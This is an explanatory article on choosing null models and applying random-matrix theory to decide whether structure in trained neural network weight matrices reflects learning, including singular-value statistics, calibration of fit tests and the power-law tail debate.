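# Null models for deciding whether structure found in network weights is real

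## What a null model is and what weights look like before training

A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers that start out random and that training adjusts until the network does its task well. Nobody designs the trained weights, so researchers who want to know what a network has learned often compute a statistic on them and look for unusual values. A null model is a way of generating comparison objects that keep some properties of the real network but lack the structure being tested for. Computing the statistic on these objects shows which values are usual. If they often produce the same value as the real network, that value is not evidence of learning.

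Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of pictures in ten categories. One of its layers has 512 inputs and 512 outputs, so its weights form a 512-by-512 matrix. This matrix has 512 singular values, which measure how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions. After training, a histogram of these values has a broad hump and some larger values to the right of it. Before training, the same layer's histogram has nearly the same hump and nothing beyond it. The hump, which holds most of the singular values, is therefore not evidence of learning, and only the values to its right need another explanation.

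### Weights, activations and singular values

A layer in this classifier takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table of weights (the weight matrix, W), adds a constant to each result and sets anything negative to zero. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations, which the next layer takes as input. Weights stay fixed once training ends, while activations change with every picture. The distinction matters because some null models randomize the weights and others randomize the activations.

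Language models use an architecture called the transformer, a stack of similar blocks. In each block, a step called attention moves information between words using four weight matrices (query, key, value and attention-output). Another step processes each word separately using two or three more matrices. The blocks pass information through the residual stream, a list of numbers for each word. Each block reads the stream and adds its output to the stream.

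Before training, the programmer fills each weight matrix with random numbers. Thamm and colleagues used Glorot initialization, which draws each weight independently from a uniform distribution centered on zero, with a variance of 2 divided by the layer's total number of inputs and outputs. For the 512 × 512 layer, the variance is 1/512 and every weight lies between about −0.077 and 0.077.

Singular value decomposition writes the matrix as a product, W = USVᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular input directions, the columns of U are perpendicular output directions, and S holds one stretching factor for each pair. The stretching factors are called singular values, the directions are called singular vectors, and the full set of singular values is called the spectrum. For the untrained 512 × 512 layer, random-matrix theory (the mathematics of large tables of random numbers) predicts singular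 values from roughly 0 to about 2. A layer of pure noise therefore roughly doubles the length of some inputs and shrinks others almost to zero, so unequal stretching alone is not evidence of learned structure.

Kurtosis describes how often a set of numbers contains extreme values. It is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the squared variance. A Gaussian distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and a few very large weights raise it. Glorot initialization draws weights from a uniform distribution, which has a kurtosis of only 1.8. If training raised such a layer's kurtosis from 1.8 to 3, anyone who assumed that untrained weights have a kurtosis of 3 would miss the change. Singular values avoid this problem because, as Thamm and colleagues note, their distribution is the same under Glorot and Gaussian initialization. The right baseline for untrained weights therefore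 depends on the statistic as well as on the network.

### The dead salmon

The best-known warning against skipping the comparison comes from brain imaging. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge what the people were feeling. They tested 8,064 voxels (small volumes of the image) for a difference between the photograph periods and rest. Sixteen voxels passed the threshold of p < 0.001, which many researchers then considered strict.

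One test in a thousand passes that threshold by chance, so about eight voxels should pass on average in a fish with no brain activity, and neighbouring voxels tend to pass together. When the team corrected for the number of tests, no voxel passed, even at a very lax threshold. In the journal version, Bennett, Baird and colleagues surveyed the fMRI studies that five journals had published in 2008. Between a quarter and two fifths of the studies, depending on the journal, had not made this correction.

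The statistical fault was multiple testing, which has a standard correction. The fish is more generally useful as a null model, because it went through the same scanner, software and threshold as a living subject would but lacked the one thing the analysis was looking for. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the idea to neural networks. It uses "dead salmon" for any case where a full analysis returns an explanation from a system known to contain no relevant mechanism, such as a language model with random weights. In the easy cases, correcting for multiple tests removes the finding. In the harder cases, the effect is large compared with chance but no larger than what a randomized network produces, so removing it takes a better comparison than chance, not a correction for the number of tests.

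### What each null model keeps and destroys

The choice of null model determines which claims a researcher can test. Suppose a researcher shuffles all 262,144 weights of the 512 × 512 layer into random positions. This keeps every value, so the kurtosis of the weights stays the same and this null cannot test a claim about kurtosis. Shuffling does change the singular values, because they depend on how the weights are arranged, so it can test a claim about the spectrum. Multiplying the matrix by a random rotation instead keeps every singular value but changes all the individual weights. Rotation therefore cannot test a claim about the spectrum, but it can test whether structure lines up with individual neurons.

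Five families of null model cover most of the work on weights.

| Null model | What it keeps | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Independent random entries | The matrix's size and the variance of its weights | Does the matrix differ from pure noise? |
| Shuffled weights | Every weight value, without its position | Does the arrangement of the weights matter, beyond their values? |
| Random rotation | Singular values, or the lengths of vectors and the angles between them | Does the structure line up with particular neurons or coordinates? |
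| Untrained network | Architecture, initialization and input data | Did training add anything? |
| Independently trained networks | Architecture and training method, with a new random start or new data | Is the finding particular to this network? |

A researcher can also make a null model by randomizing one block and leaving the rest of the network alone, or by using a checkpoint from partway through training. None of these is the correct null in general. The essay *Interpretability As A Science* gives the example of apples, which may have a lot of vitamin C compared with other foods but no more than other fruits, so "a lot" is meaningless without a stated comparison.

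### Turning null draws into a p-value

Say the test statistic is the largest singular value and the null model is a shuffle. The researcher computes the statistic on the real matrix, makes B shuffled copies, and counts the copies whose largest singular value is at least as big as the real one. Then

p = (1 + number of null draws at least as extreme) / (B + 1).

The 1 is added because, if the null model were true, the real matrix would be one more draw. Its value would be equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1, so it would come first with probability 1/(B + 1), in the top two with probability 2/(B + 1), and so on. With 50 draws the lowest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02, whether the real singular value is slightly above those of all 50 copies or a hundred times larger. Reaching 0.001 takes at least 999 draws. Shuffles take little enough compute to make that practical, but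 training networks from scratch usually takes too much, so a study that uses such networks as its null may have to accept a coarse p-value.

Leaving out the 1 is a common mistake. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, traced the correct expressions to the papers that introduced these tests (Fisher in 1935, Dwass in 1957, Barnard in 1963) and found that geneticists often used the plain fraction of draws instead. That fraction is zero whenever no draw exceeds the real value, which happens with probability 1/(B + 1) even when there is no real effect. In their example, a test of 30,000 genes with 1,000 permutations each gives around 30 p-values of exactly zero when no gene differs between the groups. Adjusting for multiple tests can't remove them, because zero multiplied by anything is still zero. The same mistake with 50 shuffles on each of 500 weight matrices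 would produce about ten p-values of zero even if none of the matrices had real structure.

A correct p-value still measures how surprising a result is under one particular null model, and the same result can be unsurprising under a stricter one. Brain-network researchers know this well from their long use of randomized networks. They make their most common null by repeatedly swapping the ends of two connections between brain regions, which preserves each region's number of connections but destroys the pattern of which regions are connected. Milisav, Bazinet and colleagues (2024), in *A simulated annealing algorithm for randomizing weighted networks*, compared this method with a new one that also preserves, almost exactly, each region's strength (the summed weight of its connections).

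In one of their networks, built from scans of 70 people, the strengths have a heavy tail, with a few hub regions far stronger than the rest. The ordinary rewiring reproduced a heavy tail in 3 of 10,000 draws, which by the formula above gives a p-value of about 0.0004. The new method reproduced it in every draw, which gives a p-value of 1. Both p-values are correct, because a heavy tail is surprising given only the number of connections at each region but is guaranteed once the null fixes the strengths themselves.

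Rubinov's 2023 article *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* uses the term "strawman" for null models that leave out what the field already knows, so that a supposedly new feature passes almost automatically. It estimates that this problem affected more than three thousand studies in a decade, and recommends comparing the data with samples that match every known feature and are otherwise as random as possible. The same problem can arise with neural network weights. A few very large weights can produce a large singular value wherever they are in the matrix, so a singular value larger than expected from independent Gaussian entries does not show that the arrangement of the weights matters. One larger than expected from shuffling the same weights would, because shuffling changes only their arrangement.

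### Three claims that need different evidence

Reports of structure in weights tend to conflate three claims: that the weights are not random, that training on the data caused the structure, and that the network uses it.

The claim that weights are not random is the easiest to support, but it implies very little. *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) tracks the weight matrices of Pythia, an openly available language model, through training. In one of the later blocks, the distribution of the value matrix's singular values developed a long right tail, much as it had in the image classifier's layer. The attention-output matrix in the same block stayed close to the random prediction, and the paper attributes the change it did show mainly to regularization, a training rule that can shrink weights whatever the text contains. A matrix can therefore differ from its starting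 point because of the training procedure rather than anything in the text.

A network's weights can match the random prediction even when the network has learned something. Thamm and colleagues give the example of a student network that learns to imitate a teacher network with random weights. A perfect student with the same architecture has learned the task completely, but spectral analysis of its weights detects only noise.

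Showing that training caused a structure requires comparison with an untrained network, because architecture and input can produce a good deal of structure without any learning. *PhysSAE* (2026) studied networks trained to solve physics equations. These networks take a position and a time as input, and their activations often correlate with physical quantities that vary smoothly. But a network with random weights also computes many smooth functions of position and time. The study therefore ran its whole analysis on five untrained networks and on networks trained for other equations, and counted a result only if it exceeded the 95th percentile of that group. Shuffling the physical quantity across positions would not have been a useful test, because a shuffle destroys smoothness and every smooth quantity in the data passed easily.

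Comparing a trained network with an untrained one can show that training mattered, but not that the content of the data did. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which measures how well small language models predict human brain responses, tests the two separately. It uses random-weight models to show what training adds beyond the architecture and the division of text into tokens. To test the role of content, it mainly compares models trained on simple stories with models trained on computer code, using the same training path for both. The CIFAR-10 histogram has only the first kind of control, so it shows that the large singular values appeared during training but not whether they depend on what was in the pictures.

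Whether the network uses a structure is a separate question. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish information that researchers can read out of a system from information that the system's later steps use. They cite work on human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those parts predicted how people categorized it. Researchers usually test whether a network uses a component by ablation, removing it and checking whether the network's behaviour changes.

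*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested whether features that pass a null test also affect the predictions their labels suggest. The experiment used sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite another network's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. Each feature was labelled with the next word (or piece of a word) whose frequency rose most, relative to its usual frequency, when the feature was active. A feature passed if that word was then more than four times as common as usual. The test rejected all sixteen fake features, which included random directions and scrambled copies. The researchers then took the highest-scoring features, removed each one's contribution from the Pythia models and checked whether predictions of its labelled word suffered more than other predictions. They did for 45% of the features the researchers could evaluate,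 and for 0.5% of control features with similar activity.

The labels clearly carry information, but the ablation gave no support for more than half of the features that passed. Some of those features may still matter. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that when researchers remove attention components from a language model, later components partly compensate, so an ablation with no visible effect is weak evidence that the removed part did nothing.

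## What random-matrix theory predicts for weights that have learned nothing

The simplest null model treats a weight matrix as a table of independent random numbers. Researchers often don't need to simulate such tables, because random-matrix theory has formulas that describe large ones. Physicists started using random matrices in the 1950s to describe the energy levels of heavy atomic nuclei, which were too complicated to calculate individually. Johnstone's *High Dimensional Statistical Inference and Random Matrices* reviews how statisticians have since applied the theory to large tables of data, and most of that work carries over to weights.

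Suppose an untrained layer has 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs, so its weight matrix has 4,096 rows and 1,024 columns. The weights are independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.02.

### The range that noise fills

The Marchenko-Pastur law describes the spectrum of such a matrix. It assumes that the entries are independent, that they have a mean of zero and the same finite variance σ², and that the matrix is large. If there are N rows and M columns, with N at least as large as M, the singular values fill the range from

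σ(√N − √M) to σ(√N + √M).

Here √N is 64 and √M is 32, so the range runs from 0.02 × 32 = 0.64 to 0.02 × 96 = 1.92. The layer stretches some inputs three times as much as others without having learned anything.

The law also gives the shape of the histogram between those ends. Let γ = M/N, and let x be a singular value divided by σ√N, which is 1.28 in this example. The density of x is

f(x) = √(4γ − (x² − 1 − γ)²) / (πγx).

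The spectrum depends only on the variance of the weights and the ratio of the matrix's two dimensions, so uniform and Gaussian starting weights with the same variance give the same spectrum. Even setting each weight to −0.02 or +0.02 by coin flip would give almost the same spectrum in a large matrix.

The spread in singular values comes from accidental overlaps between columns. Each column is a list of 4,096 random numbers with a length of about 1.28, and if the columns were exactly perpendicular, every singular value would equal that length. Two random columns are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 1/64. But there are 523,776 pairs of columns, and the largest singular values come from combinations of columns whose many small overlaps add up.

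Overlaps matter more when there are fewer rows per column. In a square matrix, the bottom of the range of singular values drops to zero, while with 16 rows per column the top is only 1.67 times the bottom. A square layer of noise stretches its inputs much less evenly than a tall one, so comparing the raw spread of singular values across layers partly measures the layers' shapes. Johnstone shows how misleading the spread can be with ten observations of ten unrelated variables, each with a true variance of 1. All ten eigenvalues of the true covariance matrix equal 1, but in a typical sample the estimates run from 0.003 to 3.07.

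### How far the largest value strays

A finite matrix doesn't stop exactly at 1.92. Craig Tracy and Harold Widom worked out how the largest eigenvalue of a random matrix fluctuates, and Johnstone gives the version that applies here. If the entries have a variance of 1, the largest squared singular value is approximately a + bT, where

a = (√(N − ½) + √(M − ½))²,

b = (√(N − ½) + √(M − ½)) × (1/√(N − ½) + 1/√(M − ½))^(1/3),

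and T is a random number from the Tracy-Widom distribution. This distribution has a mean of about −1.21, a standard deviation of about 1.27 and a longer tail on the right.

In the example, a is about 9,214 and b about 35. Taking the square root and multiplying by 0.02 gives a largest singular value that averages 1.915, with a standard deviation of just under 0.005. It exceeds 1.923 in 5% of noise matrices and 1.927 in 1% of them.

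These fluctuations are small, but they affect outlier counts. *Biwhitening Reveals the Rank of a Count Matrix* (2021) describes a natural way to estimate how many signals a noisy matrix contains, by counting the singular values above σ(√N + √M). About one noise matrix in six has a singular value above that threshold, so someone who checked 200 untrained layers like this one would expect to find an "outlier" in about 30 of them.

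The allowance has to be larger for small matrices. In Johnstone's ten-by-ten setting, the Marchenko-Pastur range for the eigenvalues ends at 4, but the Tracy-Widom approximation gives a 6% chance that the largest eigenvalue exceeds 4.25 even when the matrix has no structure. The approximation also works for very elongated matrices, such as the table in which a language model stores one row for each word or word piece in its vocabulary. El Karoui proved in *On the largest eigenvalue of Wishart matrices with identity covariance* that the same limit holds even when one dimension grows much faster than the other.

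### Signals that leave no outlier

Now suppose the layer has learned one thing. In the simplest model, its weights are the same noise plus θuvᵀ, where v is an input direction, u is an output direction and θ is the strength of the signal. For an input along v, the signal adds an output along u that is θ times as large as the input.

It would be natural to expect a slightly larger top singular value for every slight increase in θ. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché showed, for a closely related model, that this is wrong. Below a certain strength the signal leaves the largest eigenvalue where it was, and only above that strength does an outlier separate from the bulk. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, proved a version for rectangular matrices with many kinds of noise. For independent Gaussian entries the threshold is

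θ = σ(NM)^(1/4),

which is 0.02 × 45.25, or about 0.905, in the example. Above it, with t = θ/(σ√N), the largest singular value settles near

σ√N × √((1 + t²)(γ + t²)/t²).

The same theory predicts how well the top singular vectors match the true directions u and v. The table gives the match as a squared cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

| Signal strength | Largest singular value | Match with the input direction | Match with the output direction |
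|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.92 (the edge) | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 1.93 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| 1.5 | 2.14 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 3.34 | 0.95 | 0.84 |

A signal of strength 0.9 would be easy to detect if a researcher knew u and v in advance and computed uᵀWv. The noise would contribute a random number with a standard deviation of only 0.02, so the signal would be 45 standard deviations in size. The signal doesn't show up in the spectrum because the largest singular value is the maximum of xᵀWy over all pairs of unit vectors x and y, and with so many pairs, noise alone brings that maximum to 1.92.

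So a matrix with no outliers can still contain structure, even several weak signals. The theorem covers any fixed number of perpendicular signals in a large matrix, and each one has to pass the threshold by itself to produce an outlier.

Johnstone describes a case from finance in which this caused confusion. In 1989 the economist Stephen Brown simulated stock returns driven by four factors, with settings based on the New York Stock Exchange, and tried to recover the factors from the largest eigenvalues. Only the dominant market factor was visible. Matthew Harding later showed that this was because the other three factors were below the threshold with 80 time periods and between 50 and 200 stocks.

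Even when a signal produces a visible outlier, noise distorts its measured strength and direction. A signal of strength 1.5 produces a singular value of 2.14, and the estimated output direction has a squared cosine of only 0.50 with the true one, so half of its squared length is noise.

### Gaps between singular values and entries of singular vectors

Random-matrix theory also predicts the gaps between neighbouring singular values. To compare gaps from crowded and sparse parts of the spectrum, researchers rescale them so that the average gap is 1 everywhere, a step called unfolding. The rescaled gaps s then closely follow a formula known as the Wigner surmise:

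P(s) = (πs/2) exp(−πs²/4).

Under this formula, fewer than 1% of the gaps between neighboring singular values are shorter than a tenth of the average gap. If the singular values were independent of each other, nearly 10% would be.

A symmetric two-by-two matrix shows why very small gaps between eigenvalues are rare. If its diagonal entries are a and d and its off-diagonal entries are both b, its eigenvalues differ by √((a − d)² + 4b²). This gap is small only if a is near d and b is near zero. For almost any smooth distribution of the entries, the two rarely occur together, and something similar happens in large matrices. Physicists call this effect repulsion, and it is also why the largest singular value fluctuates so little.

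The Wigner surmise is a weak test for learning because it hardly depends on the details of the matrix. The matrix need not even be random. Wigner proposed random matrices as a model for the energy levels of heavy nuclei, which follow from definite physical forces. Thamm and colleagues chose the spacing test partly because its prediction is universal, whereas the spectrum itself depends on the type of random matrix. This helps when a layer fails the test, because there are fewer explanations other than learning. A pass is much weaker evidence that a layer has learned nothing, because their trained layers passed too. The example layer would also pass with a signal of strength 1.5 added, since one outlier barely affects 1,023 gaps.

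Thamm and colleagues also used the level number variance, which tests longer stretches of the spectrum. Across stretches expected to contain 100 singular values each, the actual number in a random matrix has a standard deviation of only about 1.2, compared with 10 for independent points. This test also depends only on how evenly the values are spaced after unfolding, so it cannot detect a change in the overall shape of the histogram.

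The singular vectors of a noise matrix point in random directions, so their entries look like draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero. Physicists call this the Porter-Thomas law. Since each vector has length 1, the standard deviation is 1 divided by the square root of the number of entries. In the example, that is 1/32, or about 0.031, for the input directions and 1/64 for the output directions. An entry of 0.2 in one of the input directions would be more than six standard deviations from zero, which would suggest that the direction depends unusually heavily on one input neuron.

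However, a learned direction also obeys this law as long as it is spread over many neurons with no unusual pattern in the sizes of its entries. Randomly rotating any trained matrix on both sides preserves its outlier singular values but makes all its singular vectors follow the Porter-Thomas law. The test therefore detects structure that is visible in individual neurons, but gives little evidence about other kinds.

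### When noise breaks the assumptions

Weights may fail one of these tests because they violate an assumption for reasons unrelated to the data, so a failure doesn't prove learning either.

Unequal variances can easily produce false outliers. Suppose half the rows of the example matrix have a standard deviation of 0.01 and the other half 0.0265, which keeps the average variance the same. The singular values of the noise now extend to about 2.10, and dozens of them lie above 1.92. This could happen if a programmer gives parts of a layer different starting scales, or stores two matrices with different scales as one. Dividing each row by its own standard deviation fixes the null model, but also discards any differences in scale between rows that the network learned.

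A nonzero mean can produce an outlier in the spectrum even when the mean is too small to notice in a histogram of the weights. Adding the same number c to every weight is equivalent to planting a signal of strength c√(NM), because the shift repeats across every row and column. In the example, √(NM) is 2,048, so a mean of 0.00073, less than 4% of the standard deviation, is a signal of strength 1.5 and produces an outlier near 2.14. Subtracting the mean before computing the spectrum removes this outlier.

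Heavy-tailed entries have a similar effect, because a single very large weight is itself a signal from one input neuron to one output neuron. In the example, a weight has to be about 45 standard deviations from zero to pass the threshold of 0.905. The largest of four million Gaussian weights is usually only about five standard deviations from zero.

Independent weights can produce outliers if their distribution has heavy enough tails. If the probability of a weight beyond k standard deviations falls as 1/k^α, the largest of NM weights grows roughly as (NM)^(1/α), while the threshold for producing an outlier is (NM)^(1/4) standard deviations. Large matrices will therefore have outliers when α is below 4. The fourth moment also becomes infinite at α = 4, so kurtosis has no finite value. For the very heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution, Johnstone reports that the largest eigenvalues behave like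 independent random points and the Tracy-Widom prediction fails completely.

A heavy-tailed spectrum can also come from correlations between weights of ordinary size. Martin and Hinrichs (2025) stress this distinction in *SETOL* because they find that the weights of trained networks almost always fit a Laplace distribution. That distribution has a kurtosis of 6, but the spectrum of a large matrix of independent Laplace weights still follows the Marchenko-Pastur law. The heavy tails they see in the spectra of trained networks must therefore come from something other than the sizes of the weights.

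Independence can fail before training starts. Some programmers initialize square layers as random orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their inputs without stretching them. The individual weights look Gaussian, but every singular value is exactly 1. This kind of noise has no threshold. A signal of strength 0.1 moves the largest singular value from 1 to 1.05, by the formula of Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi. In a square matrix of independent entries with the same variance, the threshold would be 1, and the same signal would leave no outlier.

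Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, changes the scale of the null model. If it halves the weights of a layer that learns nothing, the range of the singular values falls from 0.64–1.92 to 0.32–0.96. A researcher who kept using the starting scale would report a large change in a layer that contains only noise, and would overlook an outlier at 1.5 because it lies inside the old range.

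One can estimate σ from the trained weights, but strong signals inflate the estimate. Ten signals of strength 10 would raise the standard deviation of the example matrix from 0.02 to about 0.025 and the predicted edge from 1.92 to 2.43, which is enough to hide an outlier at 2.14. Researchers therefore usually fit the Marchenko-Pastur curve to the bulk alone. Thamm and colleagues set the lower end of the curve at the smallest observed singular value and adjusted the upper end and the variance to match the histogram. This describes a bulk well, but a curve this adjustable can match the histogram even when the Marchenko-Pastur law does not hold.

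### Testing the fit of a whole spectrum

Researchers often use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to measure how well a predicted distribution fits the observed values. Its statistic, D, is the largest difference at any point between the fraction of observed values below that point and the fraction the theory predicts. The standard p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the observations were independent draws from the predicted distribution. With 1,024 independent draws, D exceeds about 0.042 in 5% of cases.

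Singular values repel each other, which spaces them so evenly that their running total follows the prediction much more closely than that of independent draws would. Claeys, Fahs and colleagues (2019), in *How much can the eigenvalues of a random Hermitian matrix fluctuate?*, studied this for a family of symmetric matrices with complex entries. For m eigenvalues, D is close to (log m)/(πm), which is about 0.002 when m is 1,024. The exact constant may differ for weight matrices, but the fluctuations are still far smaller than those of independent draws. *On Cramér-von Mises statistic for the spectral distribution of random matrices* (2019) addresses the same problem for a related test and derives a new reference distribution for an approximate version of that test's statistic.

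The standard p-values are therefore much too high, and the test misses large departures. If 40 of the example's 1,024 singular values moved far beyond the edge while the rest still followed the law, D would be about 0.039. The standard p-value would be about 0.09, and a researcher using the usual 5% threshold would conclude that the spectrum was consistent with noise.

Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Detecting Overfitting in Neural Networks During Long-Horizon Grokking Using Random Matrix Theory*, measured how badly the test is calibrated. They generated 1,000 matrices of 200 by 784 Gaussian numbers and compared each spectrum with the Marchenko-Pastur law at its true scale, without fitting anything. A valid test would have produced p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, but all 1,000 were above 0.99. When they drew independent values from the Marchenko-Pastur distribution, the median p-value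 was 0.494 and 53 of the 1,000 were below 0.05, as expected.

Choosing σ to match the observed spectrum makes this worse by reducing D further. It also breaks another condition of the standard test, that the distribution be fixed in advance. Prakash and Martin note that *Biwhitening Reveals the Rank of a Count Matrix* reports average p-values of 0.95 and 0.99 for two real datasets, though it calls independent draws only a "surrogate null hypothesis". All 1,000 noise matrices had p-values above 0.95, so for a matrix of their size, a p-value of 0.95 would be a reason for suspicion even though it looks like an excellent fit.

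The solution is to simulate whole matrices instead of individual eigenvalues. The researcher generates many random matrices of the same size as the real one and applies the same centring, rescaling and fitting to each. Each simulated matrix gives one value of D, and the p-value comes from the rank of the real D among them. The eigenvalues within each simulated matrix repel one another as they should, so the comparison accounts for their dependence. It also accounts for the fitting, which improves the match for the simulated matrices too.

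Prakash and Martin calibrated the test on 1,000 Gaussian reference matrices and checked it on another 1,000. The median p-value was 0.480 and 54 of the p-values were below 0.05, so the calibration worked. They then shuffled the weights of a layer in a small network that classifies handwritten digits and applied the test to that layer. The standard test had given this layer a p-value of about 1 early in training. The calibrated test, which used a slightly different version of D, gave 0.112. This p-value is no reason to reject the null model, but the fit looks much less impressive than it did with a p-value of 1.

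The calibrated procedure still tests only whether a spectrum resembles that of a Gaussian matrix, so it could reject a layer that has learned nothing if the layer's weights have heavy tails or unequal variances. Prakash and Martin also generated reference matrices by sampling at random from the layer's own weights, which approximately preserves the distribution of weight values, but the p-values they report come from the Gaussian reference matrices.

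## Spectra of trained networks compared with random-matrix predictions

In *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, Martin and Mahoney (2018) give the best-known account of how training changes a layer's spectrum. They examined published image classifiers such as AlexNet and Inception, along with small networks they trained themselves. They used the eigenvalues of WᵀW, which are the squares of the singular values of W. In older and smaller networks they found a Marchenko-Pastur bulk with a few outliers. In nearly every large modern network the bulk had no clear edge, and the histogram decreased slowly out to very large values.

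Martin and Mahoney arranged these spectra into a sequence. At first the spectrum looks random. Then a few eigenvalues move past the edge of the bulk and separate from it as outliers. As the learned part of the matrix grows, the edge of the bulk gradually disappears, and eventually the spectrum has a heavy tail with no boundary between signal and noise. They added a pathological case, rank collapse, in which a few very large eigenvalues dominate and the matrix loses most of its other directions.

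They call their theory heavy-tailed self-regularization. Regularization is anything that stops a network from fitting accidental details of its training data. They claim that training does this by itself, and that the more it does so, the heavier the tail of the spectrum becomes. In their main experiment, they trained a small version of AlexNet on CIFAR-10 and reduced the batch size, the number of pictures in each weight update, from 500 to 2. As the batch size fell, the spectra of the fully connected layers changed from random-like to heavy-tailed, and accuracy on new pictures rose.

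This shows that the training procedure can change the spectrum while the data stay the same, but not which part of the procedure is responsible. Smaller batches make each update noisier, but they also increase the number of updates per pass through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images from 100 to 25,000.

### The tail exponent alpha

To put a number on the heaviness of a tail, researchers fit a power law. Above some starting value λ₀, they assume that the density of eigenvalues is proportional to λ^(−α). With α = 3, doubling λ divides the density by eight, and with α = 2 it divides it by four, so a smaller α means a heavier tail. A common estimate, due to Bruce Hill, uses the k largest eigenvalues and takes the next one down as λ₀:

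α = 1 + k / Σ ln(λᵢ/λ₀).

If the logarithm of λᵢ/λ₀ averages 0.5 across the tail, α is 3.

The fitted exponent α depends on where the tail is taken to start. WeightWatcher, the software that accompanies the theory, uses a method by Clauset and colleagues that tries many starting values, fits α for each, and keeps the one with the smallest Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between the fitted power law and the data. Martin and Hinrichs show a layer of the image classifier VGG19 for which two quite different starting values fit almost equally well. Loftus (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Data Quality*, instead used Hill's formula with fixed cut-offs, and the exponent of one typical trained network ranged from 1.47 to 1.87 depending on the cut-off.

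According to Martin and Hinrichs, α lies between 2 and 6 in 80–90% of the layers of large, well-trained networks. They regard 2 as ideal and lower values as a sign of overfitting. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) gives the good range as 2 to 4 and associates higher values with undertrained, nearly random layers, so a layer with α = 5 falls within only the first range. Developers use these ranges. According to the *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), the language model's developers tracked α across checkpoints in a late stage of training and used it to help choose between them.

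### Trained layers that look random

Thamm and colleagues used random-matrix theory to measure how much of a trained network still looks like noise. On CIFAR-10, they trained three copies of the 512-wide classifier from different random starts, a wider version, and a small convolutional network. They also analyzed published versions of AlexNet, VGG16 and VGG19 trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a much larger dataset.

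Researchers compared the gaps between neighbouring singular values in 22 layers with the Wigner surmise. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test never rejected it at the 5% level, and the lowest p-value was 0.16. They inferred that most of the weights remain random after training.

That inference is too strong, since passing such an insensitive test is weak evidence of randomness. The p-values are also a little suspicious, because a valid test on 22 random layers should give about four values below 0.2, but this one gave only one. Neighbouring gaps tend to compensate for each other, so they match the predicted distribution more closely than independent gaps would.

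Loftus has more direct evidence that the gaps are a poor indicator of learning. Loftus trained small classifiers of handwritten digits, some on the correct labels and some on shuffled labels that a network can only memorize. Both kinds learned more than 99% of their training labels. The table shows the results for the first layer. The gap ratio compares each gap with the next and is about 0.53 for a random matrix and 0.39 for independent values.

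| | Untrained | Correct labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new digits | – | 98.3% | 9.9% |
| Eigenvalues beyond the original noise edge | 0% | 6.4% | 76% |
| Tail exponent | 6.5 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| Gap ratio | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Three quarters of the eigenvalues in the memorizing network had moved outside the range of the original noise, but the gap ratio hadn't changed. So normal gaps in AlexNet or VGG19 are compatible with almost any amount of learning.

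The singular vectors were more informative. Thamm and colleagues tested the entries of each input singular vector against the Porter-Thomas law and averaged the p-values over 15 neighbouring vectors. In the fully connected layers of the large networks, only the vectors with the largest singular values clearly deviated from the law. In a convolutional layer of the small network, vectors at both ends of the spectrum deviated, but this result is less reliable because the matrix has only 300 singular values.

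This is good evidence that training put something in the top directions. For the remaining directions, it shows only that the individual entries have no visible pattern. Thamm and colleagues also produced a case where training improved a layer without leaving such a pattern. They trained the 512-wide classifier in a "lazy" regime, scaling up its outputs so that tiny weight changes were enough to fit the data. The second layer's spectrum stayed close to the Marchenko-Pastur law, and all its singular vectors looked random. Yet the network classified 50.4% of new pictures correctly, compared with 55.2% after normal training. Restoring only that layer's initial weights reduced accuracy to 42.3%.

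The layer had therefore learned something worth about eight percentage points, but the change in its weights was too small to see against the initial weights. Subtracting the initial weights made the change visible, because the singular vectors with the largest singular values in the difference departed from the Porter-Thomas distribution. This requires the initial weights, which developers often don't publish.

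Subtracting the initial weights doesn't always reveal learned structure either. In the random-teacher example, a perfect student can end up with the teacher's weights, apart from the order of the neurons. Subtraction then gives the difference between two independent random matrices, which is again pure noise, with a standard deviation √2 times as large. Only a comparison with the teacher would show that the student had learned anything.

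Thamm and colleagues argue that random-matrix tests work on image classifiers because the rule for telling the images apart takes up only a few directions, which stand out from the noise. They leave open how far this holds for other tasks.

### The dispute over power laws

Thamm and colleagues agreed that the spectra have heavy tails, but they doubted that the tails follow a power law. If the tails did, the exponent would be roughly the same wherever one measured it in the tail, and a plot of local estimates (a Hill plot) would have a flat stretch. They found no flat stretch in either fully connected CIFAR-10 network or in AlexNet. In VGG19 the plot was flat for intermediate eigenvalues, but the exponent roughly doubled among the largest ones.

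The usual evidence for a power law is a straight stretch on a log-log plot, but many other distributions produce one too. A lognormal density has a continuously changing slope on such a plot, but if the standard deviation of the logarithm is 2, the slope changes only from −2.0 to about −2.6 over a tenfold increase in eigenvalue. The tail of a weight spectrum often covers no more than a tenfold range. For example, if the largest singular value is three times the one where the tail starts, the eigenvalues span a factor of nine. With a few dozen points over that range, you can't distinguish a gentle curve from a line by eye.

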